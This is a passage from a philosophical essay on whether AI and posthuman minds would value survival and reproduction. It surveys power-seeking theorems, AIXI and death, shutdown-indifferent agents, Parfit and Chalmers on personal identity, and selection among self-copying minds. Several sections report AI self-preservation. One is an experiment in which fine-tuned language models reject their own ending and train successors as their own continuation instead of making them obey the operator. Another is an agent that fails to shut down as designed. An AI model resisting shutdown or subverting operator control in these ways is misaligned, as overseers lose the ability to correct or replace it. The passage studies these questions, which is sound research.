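In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to apply the theorem to trained agents. As Thorstad reconstructs their argument, they assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have produced the right behaviour in training. Many of these functions would make the agent avoid shutdown in a new situation. Thorstad replies that learners generalise: someone who has learned not to steal is unlikely to steal an unattended albino snake, even if they have never come across one before. Thorstad seems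 right to reject the assumption of equal likelihood, but the reply doesn't establish what an agent will have learned about shutdown in particular, which depends on its training.

### Desires drawn at random

Gallow starts from the same ignorance about goals and gets a more mixed result. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and gives every way the world might turn out a number for how well it would satisfy her. He draws these numbers at random. Each has the same expected value and is as likely to fall a certain distance above it as below, and no number provides information about another. Sia then chooses the action A with the highest expected utility:

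EU(A) = Σ D(W) P_A(W)

where D(W) is how strongly she desires the world W, P_A(W) is how likely she thinks W is if she does A, and the sum runs over all worlds.

If Sia faces a single choice between shutting down and staying on, with no later decisions to make, she is equally likely to prefer either. This is because for every set of desires that favours staying on, an equally probable set favours shutting down just as strongly.

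Some biases do appear in more complicated decisions. When Sia has several options, and her desires follow a normal distribution, she is more likely to choose actions whose results are predictable. An action that is sure to lead to one world has that world's full value, which may be very high or very low, while an action that might lead to any of a hundred worlds has an average value, which is usually middling and so rarely the highest. But this bias might not favour survival. Gallow points out that if Sia is a new and disruptive presence in the world, the outcome may be less predictable if she lives than if she dies.

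Sia is also biased towards keeping her desires. In Gallow's example, she can keep them and later choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make her take the first prize. She gets whichever of two outcomes she now prefers if she keeps her desires, and a third outcome if she changes them. If the values she assigns to all three outcomes come from the same distribution, she will prefer to keep her desires two times out of three. This supports Bostrom's claim about goals, at least in simple cases.

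Gallow finds one more bias, towards actions that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia, whose desires are random, can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for one of nine others. Today's prize is her favourite of the ten only a tenth of the time, so she will usually wait. Survival has the same advantage in Turner and colleagues' model. But Gallow shows that a preference for further choices can also work against survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. If she can commit to a plan in advance, she is more likely to play than to take the safe option, because many more plans begin with roulette.

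Gallow's biases are also only tendencies, so they don't support firm predictions. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to pick either. In his model, when the possible worlds include information about which action Sia took, each of her n options has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being chosen, or 12.5% when there are four.

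Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a conclusion between Turner's and Gallow's. He finds some truth in the claim that agents with many different goals will seek power, but says it may help little with prediction, because we often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing what it wants. He thinks the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Some posthuman minds might be in that position, with a vast number of later choices that they would lose by dying. But the assumption of random desires represents our ignorance of what an agent wants, and we will probably know something about minds that come from human brains or from training that humans design.

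### How an ideal agent values death

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) study a different kind of agent, AIXI, whose only goal is reward. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of a learner that no real computer could run. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward.

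AIXI's probabilities for what it will observe next can add up to less than one. If it gives one observation a probability of 0.6 and the only other possible observation a probability of 0.3, 0.1 is missing. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing part as the chance that the agent dies and observes nothing more. They prove that such an agent behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with zero reward.

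Whether the agent avoids death then depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Death is the worst possible outcome if rewards run from 0 to 1, and the best if they run from −1 to 0. The researchers prove both results for a version of the agent that already knows its environment. With non-negative rewards, it never takes an action that means certain death if some alternative has a value above zero. With negative rewards, it takes such an action whenever it can. Subtracting 1 from all the rewards turns a reward of 0.7 at every step into −0.3, and an agent that would have protected itself now seeks death. This is unusual because in an ordinary model death would be one of the states, so the same subtraction would apply to it and the agent's choices would stay the same.

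Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use this as a safety device by giving an agent negative rewards, so that it destroys itself once it is capable enough. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would bring its own dangers.

Even an AIXI agent that avoids death may misjudge the risk. It never observes its own death, so every danger it survives makes it more confident that there was no danger. The researchers prove that, whatever the true risk, its estimate of the chance of dying on its next step eventually falls to zero along the path it takes. It can still believe that other paths are deadly. For example, if it always walks away from a cliff, it gets no evidence about jumping. A mind with many copies might avoid this error, since it could watch some of them die.

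*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes proposals to give ideal agents like AIXI aims other than reward, including "knowledge-seeking agents" that want to be surprised. Such an agent would presumably have a reason to keep running as long as the world could still surprise it.

### Goals that run out

A mind with a limited task needs to survive only until the task is done. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia wants to bring somebody a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. She has a reason to avoid a fatal accident until she delivers it, but none to build defences or stockpile resources, which would delay her.

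Some limited tasks give an agent a reason to keep working after it has finished them. Bostrom considers an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them repeatedly, becoming a little more certain each time. If it wants the highest possible probability of success, and checking doesn't interfere with anything else it cares about, it always has a reason to check again. It would stop if it were content with 99% certainty or put some value on stopping.

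An agent's goal can also include its own death or shutdown. A mind that wants only to die has no reason to protect itself and will die at the first opportunity. But if it wants to shut down after finishing a mission, it has a reason to survive until then. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how training such an agent could go wrong. Steps towards shutdown are valuable because they lead to the goal, and an agent that confuses this value with reward may come to treat each step as rewarding in itself. It could then keep taking these steps indefinitely and never shut down as its designers intended.

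Thornley and others have tried to remove an agent's incentive to survive while keeping it useful. They want agents that have preferences between lives of the same length, but none between a shorter life and a longer one. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button would extend the game. The agents learned to choose at random between short and long games, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had. Thorstad objects that this wastes opportunities, because an agent that always extended the game could collect far more. Even if he is right, an agent can pursue a goal competently for as long as it runs without having a reason to run longer. So far, researchers have shown this only for simple agents on small grids.

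### One mind or many copies

The instrumental argument for individual survival is strongest when a mind is hard to replace. The first superintelligence might be hard to replace if the humans around it did not share its goals and could alter or delete it. A mind that can copy itself is usually much easier to replace. A copy might not preserve everything the original cared about in its own life, but if it has the same skills and goals, it can pursue those goals equally well. The technology that makes posthuman minds so capable may therefore weaken their instrumental reasons to care about surviving as individuals. They would still have reason to ensure that a capable agent with their goals exists somewhere.

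Copying could serve that purpose well. If each copy has an independent 10% chance of destruction over the next century, one copy gives a 90% chance that a guardian will remain, two give 99% and three give 99.9%. The second copy adds nine percentage points and the third less than one, so a mind with a limited goal would eventually find further copies not worth the hardware. A mind that wants as many digits of pi as possible has no stopping point, because every additional copy can calculate more digits.

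Even limited goals might lead to expansion if expansion took few enough resources. Bostrom imagines spacecraft that repair and reproduce themselves, so a mind could colonise much of the reachable universe by launching just one. A mind that cared only about its home planet might still launch one to bring back computing power or build better defences. Benson-Tilsen and Soares formalise part of this reasoning. They model a universe divided into regions and show that an agent loses nothing by exploiting a region it does not care about, provided that the work there yields at least as many resources as it uses. If the resources it gains would help it achieve its goals elsewhere, it has a reason to exploit the region.

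But each copy risks value drift. If every copy has an independent 1% chance of acquiring different goals, a mind that makes a hundred of them has about a 63% chance of creating at least one potential rival. A mind that ranks its goals above its survival would therefore make only as many copies as it could keep faithful to those goals, unless it could tolerate the few that changed. It would also have no instrumental reason to keep copies that were no longer useful. The forest's guardian might make a thousand copies of itself for a bad fire season and delete 990 of them when the rain came.

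## What counts as survival for a mind that can be copied?

When a mind that guards a forest deletes 990 of its thousand copies, it loses nothing it cares about, because the forest is as safe as before. A mind that valued survival for its own sake would have to work out whether each deletion was a death.

The uploaded mathematician lost their body but kept their memories and character. Editing could also separate memories from desires, so that a mind remembered loving mathematics but no longer loved it.

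Suppose a fire on Friday destroys the machine running a mind, and engineers restore the mind from Monday's backup. Now suppose there is no fire, but on Friday the engineers reset the mind to its state on Monday. Either way, the same program is left with the same memories, and the same four days are missing. Yet most of us would call the restoration a rescue and the reset a harm, because we compare each with what would have happened otherwise.

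### Parfit's argument from division

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Personal Identity* (1971) that you could have everything that matters in survival even if nobody in the future was you. His argument begins with a surgeon who moves your brain into another body. The person who wakes up has your character and seems to remember your life, and most people would agree that this person is you. People have survived with half their brains destroyed, so you would presumably survive if the surgeon transplanted one half and destroyed the other. In a case Parfit takes from the philosopher David Wiggins, the surgeon transplants each half into a different body. Two people wake up with your character and your apparent memories.

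Parfit considers what would happen to you if each half of your brain were successfully transplanted into a different body. One possibility is that you die, but you would have survived if only one transplant had worked, and Parfit asks how a double success could be a failure. Another is that you are one of the two resulting people, but the halves are exactly alike, so nothing could make you one rather than the other. The remaining possibility is that you are both.

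Parfit describes what a divided mind would be like by imagining that he can disconnect the two halves of his brain at will. Near the end of a maths exam, he splits his mind, tries a different method with each hand, and then reunites it to write up the better answer. Neither stream of thought is aware of the other, but it seems right to say that one person had both. But the two people in Wiggins's case never reunite. They could live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognise each other if they met. If they fought a duel and one of them died, we would have to decide how many people were left and whether the death was murder or suicide.

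Parfit suggests that we stop asking which of the two resulting people you are. Your relation to each contains everything that an ordinary survivor has, and the only unusual thing is that there are two of them. He says that treating the loss of identity through division as death is to "confuse nought with two". He compares someone who does this to someone who refuses a drug that would double their remaining years, since division also provides extra years of life, but at the same time instead of one after the other.

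Parfit (1993) later summarized the argument that identity cannot be what matters in survival. Identity is one-to-one, since one person cannot be identical with two different people. But what matters in survival can hold between one person and two resulting people, as it does when a person divides.

The second line is the one to dispute. It assumes that if your relation to one survivor is good enough, the existence of another survivor cannot change that. Having a double could cause trouble, because two people would have a claim to one house and one marriage, but this trouble does not make division as bad as death.

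The philosopher David Lewis tried to defend the view that identity is what matters in survival. He proposed that two people were present all along and shared every moment before the operation, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. Parfit replied in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* (1976) that this links the present to the survival of the wrong person. Call the two people Ann and Beth, and suppose that Ann dies soon after the operation. A moment they shared before the operation is linked to Beth's later life by memory and character, and both that moment and that later life belong to Beth, but this does not mean that Ann survives. Lewis can say that somebody present before the operation survives, but not that everyone does, even though Ann and Beth both have the same links to Beth's later life.

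### Surviving to a degree

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that what matters in survival is Relation R, which is psychological connectedness, psychological continuity or both, with the right kind of cause. Two stages of a life are connected when direct links join them, such as a memory of an earlier experience or an intention that the later person carries out. They are continuous when overlapping chains of strong connections join them. DeLancey, in *Parfit on Identity and Continuity*, explains that continuity is transitive but connectedness is not. If you remember much of last year, and last year you remembered much of the year before, you are continuous with yourself two years ago even if you now remember nothing from that time.

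The difference between continuity and direct connection would matter far more to a mind that lived for thousands of years. Suppose that a posthuman mind keeps a random 90% of its memories and traits each century. About 35% of the originals remain after ten centuries, and about half of one percent after fifty. Continuity holds throughout, because each century's mind keeps most of what the previous one had, but the direct connections to the original mind have almost gone. The mind has survived in the sense of continuity, but if it wanted to stay much as it was, it has mostly failed.

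Identity is all-or-nothing, but Parfit thought that most of the relations that matter in survival come in degrees. A mind that agreed with him could regard gradual change as a partial loss, and the deletion of one copy among several as less than death. He also thought that believing in a deep, all-or-nothing self makes people more depressed by ageing and death. If he was right, minds that grew used to copying might lose that belief and, with it, some of their fear of death. Still, people often keep fearing things after an argument has convinced them that they shouldn't, and an accurate emulation of a human would probably do the same.

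### Is an upload the same person?

Parfit's view has several rivals. According to biological theories, you survive only if your brain or organism does. According to closest-continuer theories, you survive as whatever later being is most closely related to you, if the relation is close enough. Other philosophers think that identity is a further fact beyond the physical and psychological ones, so a future experience either is or is not yours, even if no evidence could tell us which.

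In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers applies these theories to emulations, starting with whether an upload would be conscious at all. He considers replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that work in exactly the same way, so that behaviour never changes. Consciousness seems unlikely to vanish when a single neuron is replaced. If it faded gradually, someone with very little experience left would still sincerely insist that nothing had changed. Chalmers thinks it more plausible that consciousness remains. The argument assumes that a computer can do everything a neuron does, and Seth, who suspects that only living things can be conscious, would not accept its conclusion.

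Even a conscious upload might be somebody else. A twin who matched you molecule for molecule would have the same kinds of experience as you, but killing you and sparing the twin would still be killing you. Chalmers develops this into an argument against uploading. If technicians scan Dave without harming him and run the result on a computer, there are two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. It is natural to think that BioDave is Dave and keeps his friends and possessions, while DigiDave is a copy. If DigiDave is not Dave when the brain survives, it is hard to see how destroying the brain could turn him into Dave.

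Chalmers also gives an argument on the other side. If technicians replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with equivalent circuits, he seems to survive the first month, the second, and so on until the hundredth, when nothing biological is left. They could do the same over a few hours or minutes. If he survives all of these, he would presumably survive an instant replacement too. One could answer that identity fades along the way, or that the intermediate stages, which an instant upload lacks, carry it from the brain to the computer.

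The two arguments reach opposite conclusions, so at least one of them must fail. Chalmers thinks an optimist's best reply to the case of BioDave and DigiDave is to treat it as division, in which Dave survives as both without being identical to either. He leans towards optimism, but would hesitate before letting anyone destroy his brain to upload him. He is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual uploading.

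Philosophers as a group are more pessimistic. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports surveys that asked about a teletransporter, a machine that destroys your body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. In a set of leading departments in 2009, 36.2% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards calling this survival, and 31.1% towards calling it death. In comparable departments in 2020, the figures were 36.0% and 34.3%. The broader 2020 survey, which covered many more departments, found 35.2% for survival and 40.1% for death. It also asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, and found 27.5% for survival and 54.2% for death.

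The majority against uploading may be larger because some philosophers doubt that computers can be conscious, whereas a teletransporter produces another living brain. Philosophers' answers also depend heavily on their theory of identity. Chalmers reports that in 2009, philosophers who held a psychological view favoured survival in the teletransporter by 67% to 22%, while those who held a biological view favoured death by 70% to 12%.

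These votes do not establish who is right, and they may not predict what uploads will believe. People who think destructive uploading is death have good reason to refuse it, at least while they are healthy. The first uploads would therefore probably come from the minority who expect to survive, and an accurate emulation would start out with that belief.

### One hour's work

Suppose the mathematician's emulation wants to check a long proof without interrupting other work. Technicians copy the emulation onto a second machine. The copy spends an hour on the proof and reports that it is correct. The technicians then delete the copy. The original receives the report but none of the copy's memories.

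On the biological view, the mathematician died when the technicians sliced up the brain, so nothing that happens to either program can save or kill that person. Someone who favours physical continuity might still identify each emulation with a particular process on a particular machine. On that view, the copy was a new individual that lived for an hour, so making it was a kind of reproduction and deleting it ended a life. Someone who believes in a further fact about identity could agree, but might also think we can't know which program, if either, is the mathematician.

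On the closest-continuer view, the original is the mathematician because it carries on without a break, and the copy is someone else. But if a fire had destroyed the original's machine halfway through the hour, the copy would have become the closest continuer. The mathematician would then have survived by being copied, even though the fire changed nothing about the copy itself. Many people think that whether the copy is the mathematician should not depend on what happens to another machine.

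Parfit's view implies that the mathematician has little to fear before the copying. One of the mathematician's two futures will last only an hour, but the longer one contains what matters in ordinary survival. Once the hour has begun, the copy's position is harder to assess. Nobody will remember its work on the proof or carry out any intention it forms during the hour, but almost everything else about it will continue in the original.

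The copy loses about as much as a person who forgets an evening after drinking too much, if what matters is that most of one's memories and character continue somewhere. Its loss is much greater if what matters is having a future that grows out of one's present thoughts, because the copy has no such future. The argument from division does not settle this, because it concerns a person who will have two successors, while the copy and the original are more like the successors themselves. On either account, the loss would grow with time. A copy that had worked alone for ten years might have changed many of its beliefs and fallen in love, and the original could not replace it.

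So the same act of copying can be reproduction, a means of survival, or merely a way to get more work done, depending on the theory and on what happens to the original. Selection gives a different verdict because it depends only on what the lineage leaves behind. A copy that makes no further copies before its deletion leaves no descendants. It affects the growth of the lineage only indirectly, for example if its hour of work pays for more hardware. (Whether copies would accept deletion for the sake of a group is a separate matter.)

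### Minds that share memories and skills

We can at least count the minds in these cases, but even that might be impossible if software agents traded memories and skills as freely as Bostrom imagines. He suggests they might resemble a "functional soup" more than a society of separate people who each last for some time.

For example, the mathematician's emulation, the forest's guardian and the mind that calculates pi might share a data centre. The guardian copies the mathematician's modelling skills to predict fires. The pi calculator copies the mathematician's memories of number theory, and the mathematician replaces some slow reasoning with a module from the guardian. After a few years of these trades, many programs contain the same memories and every program has parts from several sources. If we searched for the mathematician's memories and abilities, we would find some of them in almost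 every program. Relation R would hold, in varying degrees, between many earlier minds and many later ones.

If we instead distinguish the members by their final values, we get what Bostrom calls "teleological threads". The guardian's thread would consist of whatever processes were working to protect the forest at any given time. It could continue after losing every memory and skill it began with, but it would end if its last process changed its goal to selling timber.

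This fits the guardian well, since it cares only about the forest. But if two guardians that had never been in contact happened to share a goal, we would have to decide whether they were one thread or two. If sharing a goal is enough to make them one, you could survive as a stranger who had never heard of you. Parfit's relation rules this out because it requires the right kind of causal connection, and Bostrom's threads may need a similar condition.

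Final values are less useful for telling apart minds that want to survive for their own sake than minds whose goals concern the outside world. The mathematician, who has always been afraid of death, has their own survival as a final goal. If another program copied this goal, it might want its own survival instead, and the two programs could become rivals even though their goals were worded identically. To decide which program was still pursuing the mathematician's goal, we would already need to know which one was the mathematician.

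Bostrom remarks that people often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what those values are. An upload with equally vague values would be hard to identify over time by its values, even if it never swapped anything with other minds.

### What "I" refers to for a language model

Language models already present some of these problems, whether or not they have minds. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), Murray Shanahan observes that when a human says "I", the word can reasonably be taken to refer to their living body, including the brain. For a language model, "I" could refer to the network and its weights (the numbers set during training), or to the running process that produced the word. Since a process can serve many users at once, "I" could also mean all of its concurrent instances, or only the one serving a particular user.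 It might even mean the model plus the suspended state of a single conversation.

Chalmers favours something close to this last answer. His *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* argues that we talk to virtual entities bound to the memory of a conversation, not to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. Different machines may produce one entity's successive replies, just as several computers may store an online shopping basket that the customer treats as one thing. He calls these entities "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which leaves open whether they have genuine mental states. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this account focuses on the mechanics of the conversation and neglects phenomenology, or what experience is like from within.

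Another candidate is the character that a model plays. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that users project these characters, partly because several models may contribute to one character's lines within a conversation, so there is no continuous mind that the character could be. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) defend the view that characters could have minds and persist psychologically.

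In *The Pando Problem* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit suggests that our intuitions about plants may sometimes be more useful for thinking about AI than intuitions about people. Pando, a grove of aspens in Utah, has about 47,000 genetically identical trunks growing from one root system. Each trunk is an individual in that you can cut it down without felling the others, but the grove is also a single organism. Similarly, one neural network can support many characters. Kulveit also expects that engineers could recreate a character on a different network by training that network on enough examples of how the character talks. He compares this to a *tulku*, a child whom Tibetan Buddhists recognise as a reincarnated teacher and raise as the same person.

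A language model that wanted to survive would protect different things depending on what it took itself to be. A model that identified with its weights could accept being stored as a file for a thousand years, but would regard further training as a threat. One that identified with a conversation would want the user to keep coming back. One that identified with its character could accept the deletion of its network if somebody saved enough transcripts, and one that identified with its whole model family could accept being replaced by a successor.

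Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested whether models behave this way. They took five language models and trained separate versions of each to identify with its weights, its running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short exchanges about what it was, what would count as the same individual, and when it would end. They removed anything from the exchanges that expressed a desire or implied that ending was bad.

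They then asked the models to approve or reject proposals to end one of these things while keeping the rest. On average, every version was more likely than the original models to reject the loss of what it identified with, by between 8 percentage points (for goals) and 52 (for the running process). Resistance to losing other things mostly fell. The training contained no reason to avoid ending, so the models had presumably learned an aversion to it elsewhere, perhaps from human writing, and the new training directed that aversion at what each version identified with.

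Hao and Ho also described an identical deployment running elsewhere, with the same weights, memory, goal and preferences. They asked the models whether it was them, whether it could replace them, and whether they would approve another copy that nobody needed for the work. The results, averaged over the five models, were:

| What the model identifies with | Says an identical copy is itself | Accepts replacement by an identical copy | Accepts replacement by an unrelated model | Approves an extra copy of itself |
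|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Family | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% |
| Running process | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |

Models that identified with their weights usually objected to losing them, but most accepted deletion when the same weights would continue elsewhere. Models that identified with a running process rejected both kinds of replacement, since that process would end either way. The models were choosing among set answers in imaginary situations, and they had been trained on what would count as their end. The experiment therefore shows that models can apply a conception of themselves to new cases, but not that they would act to protect themselves.

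The last column is more surprising, because nothing in the training implied that more copies were better. Hao and Ho found a similar pattern when they asked models to configure a more capable successor. The original models chose to make the successor follow the human operator 96% of the time. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose this less than half the time, and in 43% to 48% of cases they trained the successor as their own continuation. For a model that identifies with its family, building a successor is a way of continuing to exist, so a wish to survive can also be a reason to reproduce.

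## Would competition bring back the goal of reproducing?

A mind that didn't see its successors as a continuation of itself, or didn't care about surviving, might have no interest in reproducing. But if some minds copy themselves and others don't, the copiers will make up a growing share of the population. Some writers have concluded that the drive to reproduce would persist, or return, even if most posthuman minds cared little about it.

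### The dispute over uploads

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Against the Empire* (2008), accused many futurists of inconsistency. They explain human expansion by drives that natural selection gave us, yet they expect minds that are no longer biological to pursue the same goals with better tools. Ćirković thought that in a society of uploads, biological imperatives such as leaving many healthy offspring would become minor motives and might disappear.

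Ćirković's main example comes from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which uploaded minds live in virtual cities. They have no genes to pass on and need little except energy. They can copy themselves easily, and some copies travel to other galaxies and later merge again if they are willing. Ćirković thought selection would not operate in this society, because it has no threatening environment, no biological competition and no shortage of room. He expected advanced civilisations to resemble compact city-states more than empires. They would concentrate on computing efficiently, which is harder across a large territory because signals take time to cross it. They need not leave even when their star ages, because the gravitational field of its remnant holds at least ten times as much usable energy as fusion releases.

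Hanson replied on the blog Overcoming Bias that there can be "genes without DNA", and that selection does not need violence or great expense. He added that Egan's silence about selection was no evidence that the society Egan imagined lacked it. A follow-up post, *Transcend Or Die*, quotes this reply and argues more bluntly that evolution "is not a game you can win by forfeiting", because individuals who give up reproducing only select against themselves and do not change the competition they have left.

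Hanson is right that selection would continue, since it needs neither genes nor scarce resources. If some of Egan's uploads copy themselves more often than others, and the copies share their originals' temperament, the frequent copiers will become more common. Easy copying and ample room, which Ćirković took as signs that selection had ended, would let them spread faster.

Ćirković also suggested that a mechanism other than natural selection might dominate, such as Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring inherit what their parents acquired during life. Copies of an upload would inherit everything it had learned. But this is another way for offspring to resemble their parents, so selection would continue. He also mentioned genetic drift, or random change in a population's makeup. Drift matters most in small populations and for traits that hardly affect reproduction, but a habit of copying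 oneself affects reproduction a great deal.

None of this refutes Ćirković's claim about motives, but that claim overlooks that a desire can outlast the conditions that produced it, as our taste for sugar has. An accurate emulation of someone who longed for children would still long for them in a virtual city with no genes or infants. Ćirković's prediction is more plausible for artificial minds that never had such desires, or for uploads that had edited them out.

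### How quickly a minority could take over

If a peaceful civilisation converted or killed 99% of its expansionists, the remaining 1% would regain their former numbers after about 6.64 doublings (log₂ 100). *Transcend Or Die* concludes that a future without expansionists would require complete and permanent success. The civilisation would have to find every new expansionist group and force it to change or die. A group overlooked for one doubling period would have twice the resources to defend itself.

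Expansionists take longer to dominate if everybody else stays alive. Suppose 99 million minds never copy themselves and one million double regularly. The copiers equal the others in number after about 6.6 doublings and make up 99% of the population after 13.3, when they number 9.8 billion. The other 99 million may all still be alive. Bostrom distinguishes two ways in which competitors can beat a type of mind. They can take its resources until it dies out, or they can outgrow it so that it controls an ever smaller share of the world. The growth calculation shows only that the non-copiers would be outgrown, which is the milder of the two defeats.

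A small advantage is also enough, given time. If one type grows faster than another by a fraction s in each generation, the ratio of the faster type to the slower grows by a factor of 1 + s. To go from 1% to 99% of the population, the faster type must raise this ratio from 1/99 to 99, which is a 9,801-fold increase. The number of generations this takes is

t = ln 9,801 / ln(1 + s)

| Growth advantage per generation | Generations to go from 1% to 99% | If a generation lasts 30 years | If a generation lasts one day |
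|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 924 | 27,700 years | 2.5 years |
| 10% | 96 | 2,900 years | 3 months |
| 100% | 13 | 400 years | 2 weeks |

At the pace of human generations, a 1% advantage would take longer than recorded history to transform a population. Bostrom expects that an upload population could double in days or less. If one upload and its copies doubled in number every day, there would be 8.6 billion after 33 days.

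Bostrom points out that freely copying minds would eventually outgrow their resources. Their numbers would grow exponentially, while their resources would grow only as a power of time, even if we colonised space in all directions at the speed of light. Average income would fall until most minds could not afford to copy themselves often. A government that guaranteed every upload a minimum income and let them all reproduce freely would soon go bankrupt. People have grown richer over the past two centuries because the economy has grown faster than the population, which Bostrom attributes partly to humans reproducing slowly and having limited interest in reproducing.

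Once resources run short, the total population stops growing, but its makeup can still change. Success then requires getting and keeping hardware, which may depend more on productivity than on eagerness to copy. The formula also assumes that the faster type keeps its advantage and that its copies stay the same type. A singleton that controlled who could make copies might remove the advantage.

*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) reaches a conclusion close to Ćirković's but accepts that AIs could evolve. (The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations.) The paper argues that evolving AIs would face the same pressure to cooperate as living things do. They would also benefit less and less from additional material resources, so on the whole they might have no incentive to colonise entire galaxies. Even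 if this is true of most minds, there could be exceptions. The mind that wants as many digits of pi as possible values the billionth computer as much as the first, and a small minority of such minds would be enough to start the growth described above unless the cooperators restrained them.

### What competition might leave behind

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom describes two futures that competition among uploads might produce. He uses them to argue against the comfortable view that evolution tends towards things we value, but doesn't predict either one.

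In the first, technicians learn to separate an uploaded mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An upload can then rent an arithmetic module to do its accounts instead of keeping its own. It might also buy language skills, and eventually pay an executive module to inspect its goals and manage its affairs. Some uploads prefer to do their own thinking, but they are less efficient, so the others outcompete them. The result may be a rich and technologically advanced economy in which nobody is conscious.

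This depends on modules working better apart than in bundles that resemble human minds. Bostrom acknowledges that a mathematics module might work well only with a language module tailored to it, and that both might need a matching executive module. But he sees no good reason to be confident that the human arrangement is best for anything except human neurons.

In the other future, the workers remain conscious but have nothing to enjoy. In our ancestors' environment, humour, love, games and art were compatible with reproductive success and sometimes contributed to it. If the fittest uploads are those that do repetitive work without a break, uploads that take time off for such things will become rarer.

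Bostrom doubts that much of what we value, such as play and music, would survive by serving as a signal, as the peacock's tail has. Only a healthy peacock can grow such a tail, so peahens have reason to be impressed by it. But many animal displays serve to attract mates, which uploads would not need for reproduction. An upload that wanted to prove its abilities to an employer could let an auditor inspect its mind directly, which might take far less effort than writing a symphony.

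Neither future requires any mind to want offspring, so competition could make reproduction more common while making the goal of reproducing less common. The overworked uploads could multiply because their work pays for hardware, even if they would rather do something else. In the outsourced economy, there may be no minds left to want anything, even though the modules keep multiplying.

### Multiplying with and without the desire to

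Consider three minds that each double their numbers every day. The pi calculator makes copies because they can find more digits. A bookkeeping program dislikes being copied, but businesses keep buying copies because it is good with figures. The third mind wants descendants for their own sake. As long as they and their copies all multiply at the same rate, selection does not favour any of them over the others. (Customers' demand also affects which AI models get copied today.)

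The minds may behave differently when multiplying conflicts with something else they want or depend on. The pi calculator must eventually use its hardware to calculate. If this makes its lineage grow 1% more slowly than its rivals in each generation, the lineage will shrink from 99% of the population to 1% in a little over 900 generations. It might avoid this by postponing its calculations and copying its rivals' strategy in the meantime. The bookkeeper stops spreading when businesses have all the bookkeepers they need. The mind that wants descendants for their own sake has no competing use for its resources, and it has a reason to look for another way of multiplying when one stops working.

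This is roughly why Hanson expects descendants who know that they value having more descendants. In *On Evolved Values*, he argues that the prediction would hold under very different institutions. If mobs punished anyone who broke their norms, selection would favour minds good at pleasing mobs. If a world government rationed reproduction, selection would favour minds good at winning its approval. Hanson thinks that in each case these minds would seek approval as a means to having more descendants.

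He also warns that a group isn't necessarily winning the evolutionary contest just because something it promotes is spreading. Suppose a group succeeds in making purple more popular, but the effort leaves it with fewer descendants than its rivals. As the group dwindles, purple will eventually decline too. Similarly, building a useful bridge may benefit everyone today but make bridge-builders rarer in future if it leaves them with fewer descendants.

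This reasoning works best when each generation gets its values from its parents. Celibate monks have kept their way of life going for well over a thousand years by recruiting other people's children. They depend on a surrounding population that reproduces, but they don't have to want children themselves. A posthuman mind that could persuade others, or rewrite them with their consent, might spread its values in the same way.

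How many descendants a mind has depends on many things besides how much it wants them. Suppose that minds with an intense desire for descendants are poor planners and double every three days, while minds with a milder desire are better engineers and double every two. The average strength of the desire will fall as the engineers become a larger share of the population. Minds with both the intense desire and the engineering skill might eventually outgrow both groups, but they would have to arise first. Hanson's prediction therefore depends on suitable variants arising, as well as on plenty of time. He also allows that there could be a stable state in which maximising reproduction happens to serve some other set of values, though he thinks it would be hard to maintain for long.

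Hanson later revised the prediction in *More On Evolved Values*. He still thinks it would make sense for agents to know, somewhere inside, that they simply want long-term evolutionary influence. But he now compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose job is to make a good impression on others. A press secretary would do better to announce values other than influence, because people use professed values to show which allies they intend to support, and allies help one another gain influence. Since agents have different allies, their professed values would remain varied. Future values might therefore look more like present human ones than Hanson first thought.

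The revision makes the prediction harder to test, because a mind that sincerely loved justice and one that secretly wanted only descendants might profess the same values. We could tell them apart only when justice and reproduction conflicted. Hanson notes that the more closely others can monitor an agent's decisions, the less it can depart from its professed values without risking charges of hypocrisy.

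Bostrom's auditors would make secrecy even harder. If potential allies could inspect a mind's goals, they might refuse to cooperate with one that would abandon them whenever that let it make more copies of itself. A mind that really valued its allies, and could prove it, might get better terms from them and end up with more copies. In those conditions, competition would favour a sincere final goal other than reproduction.

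### Why people stopped having large families

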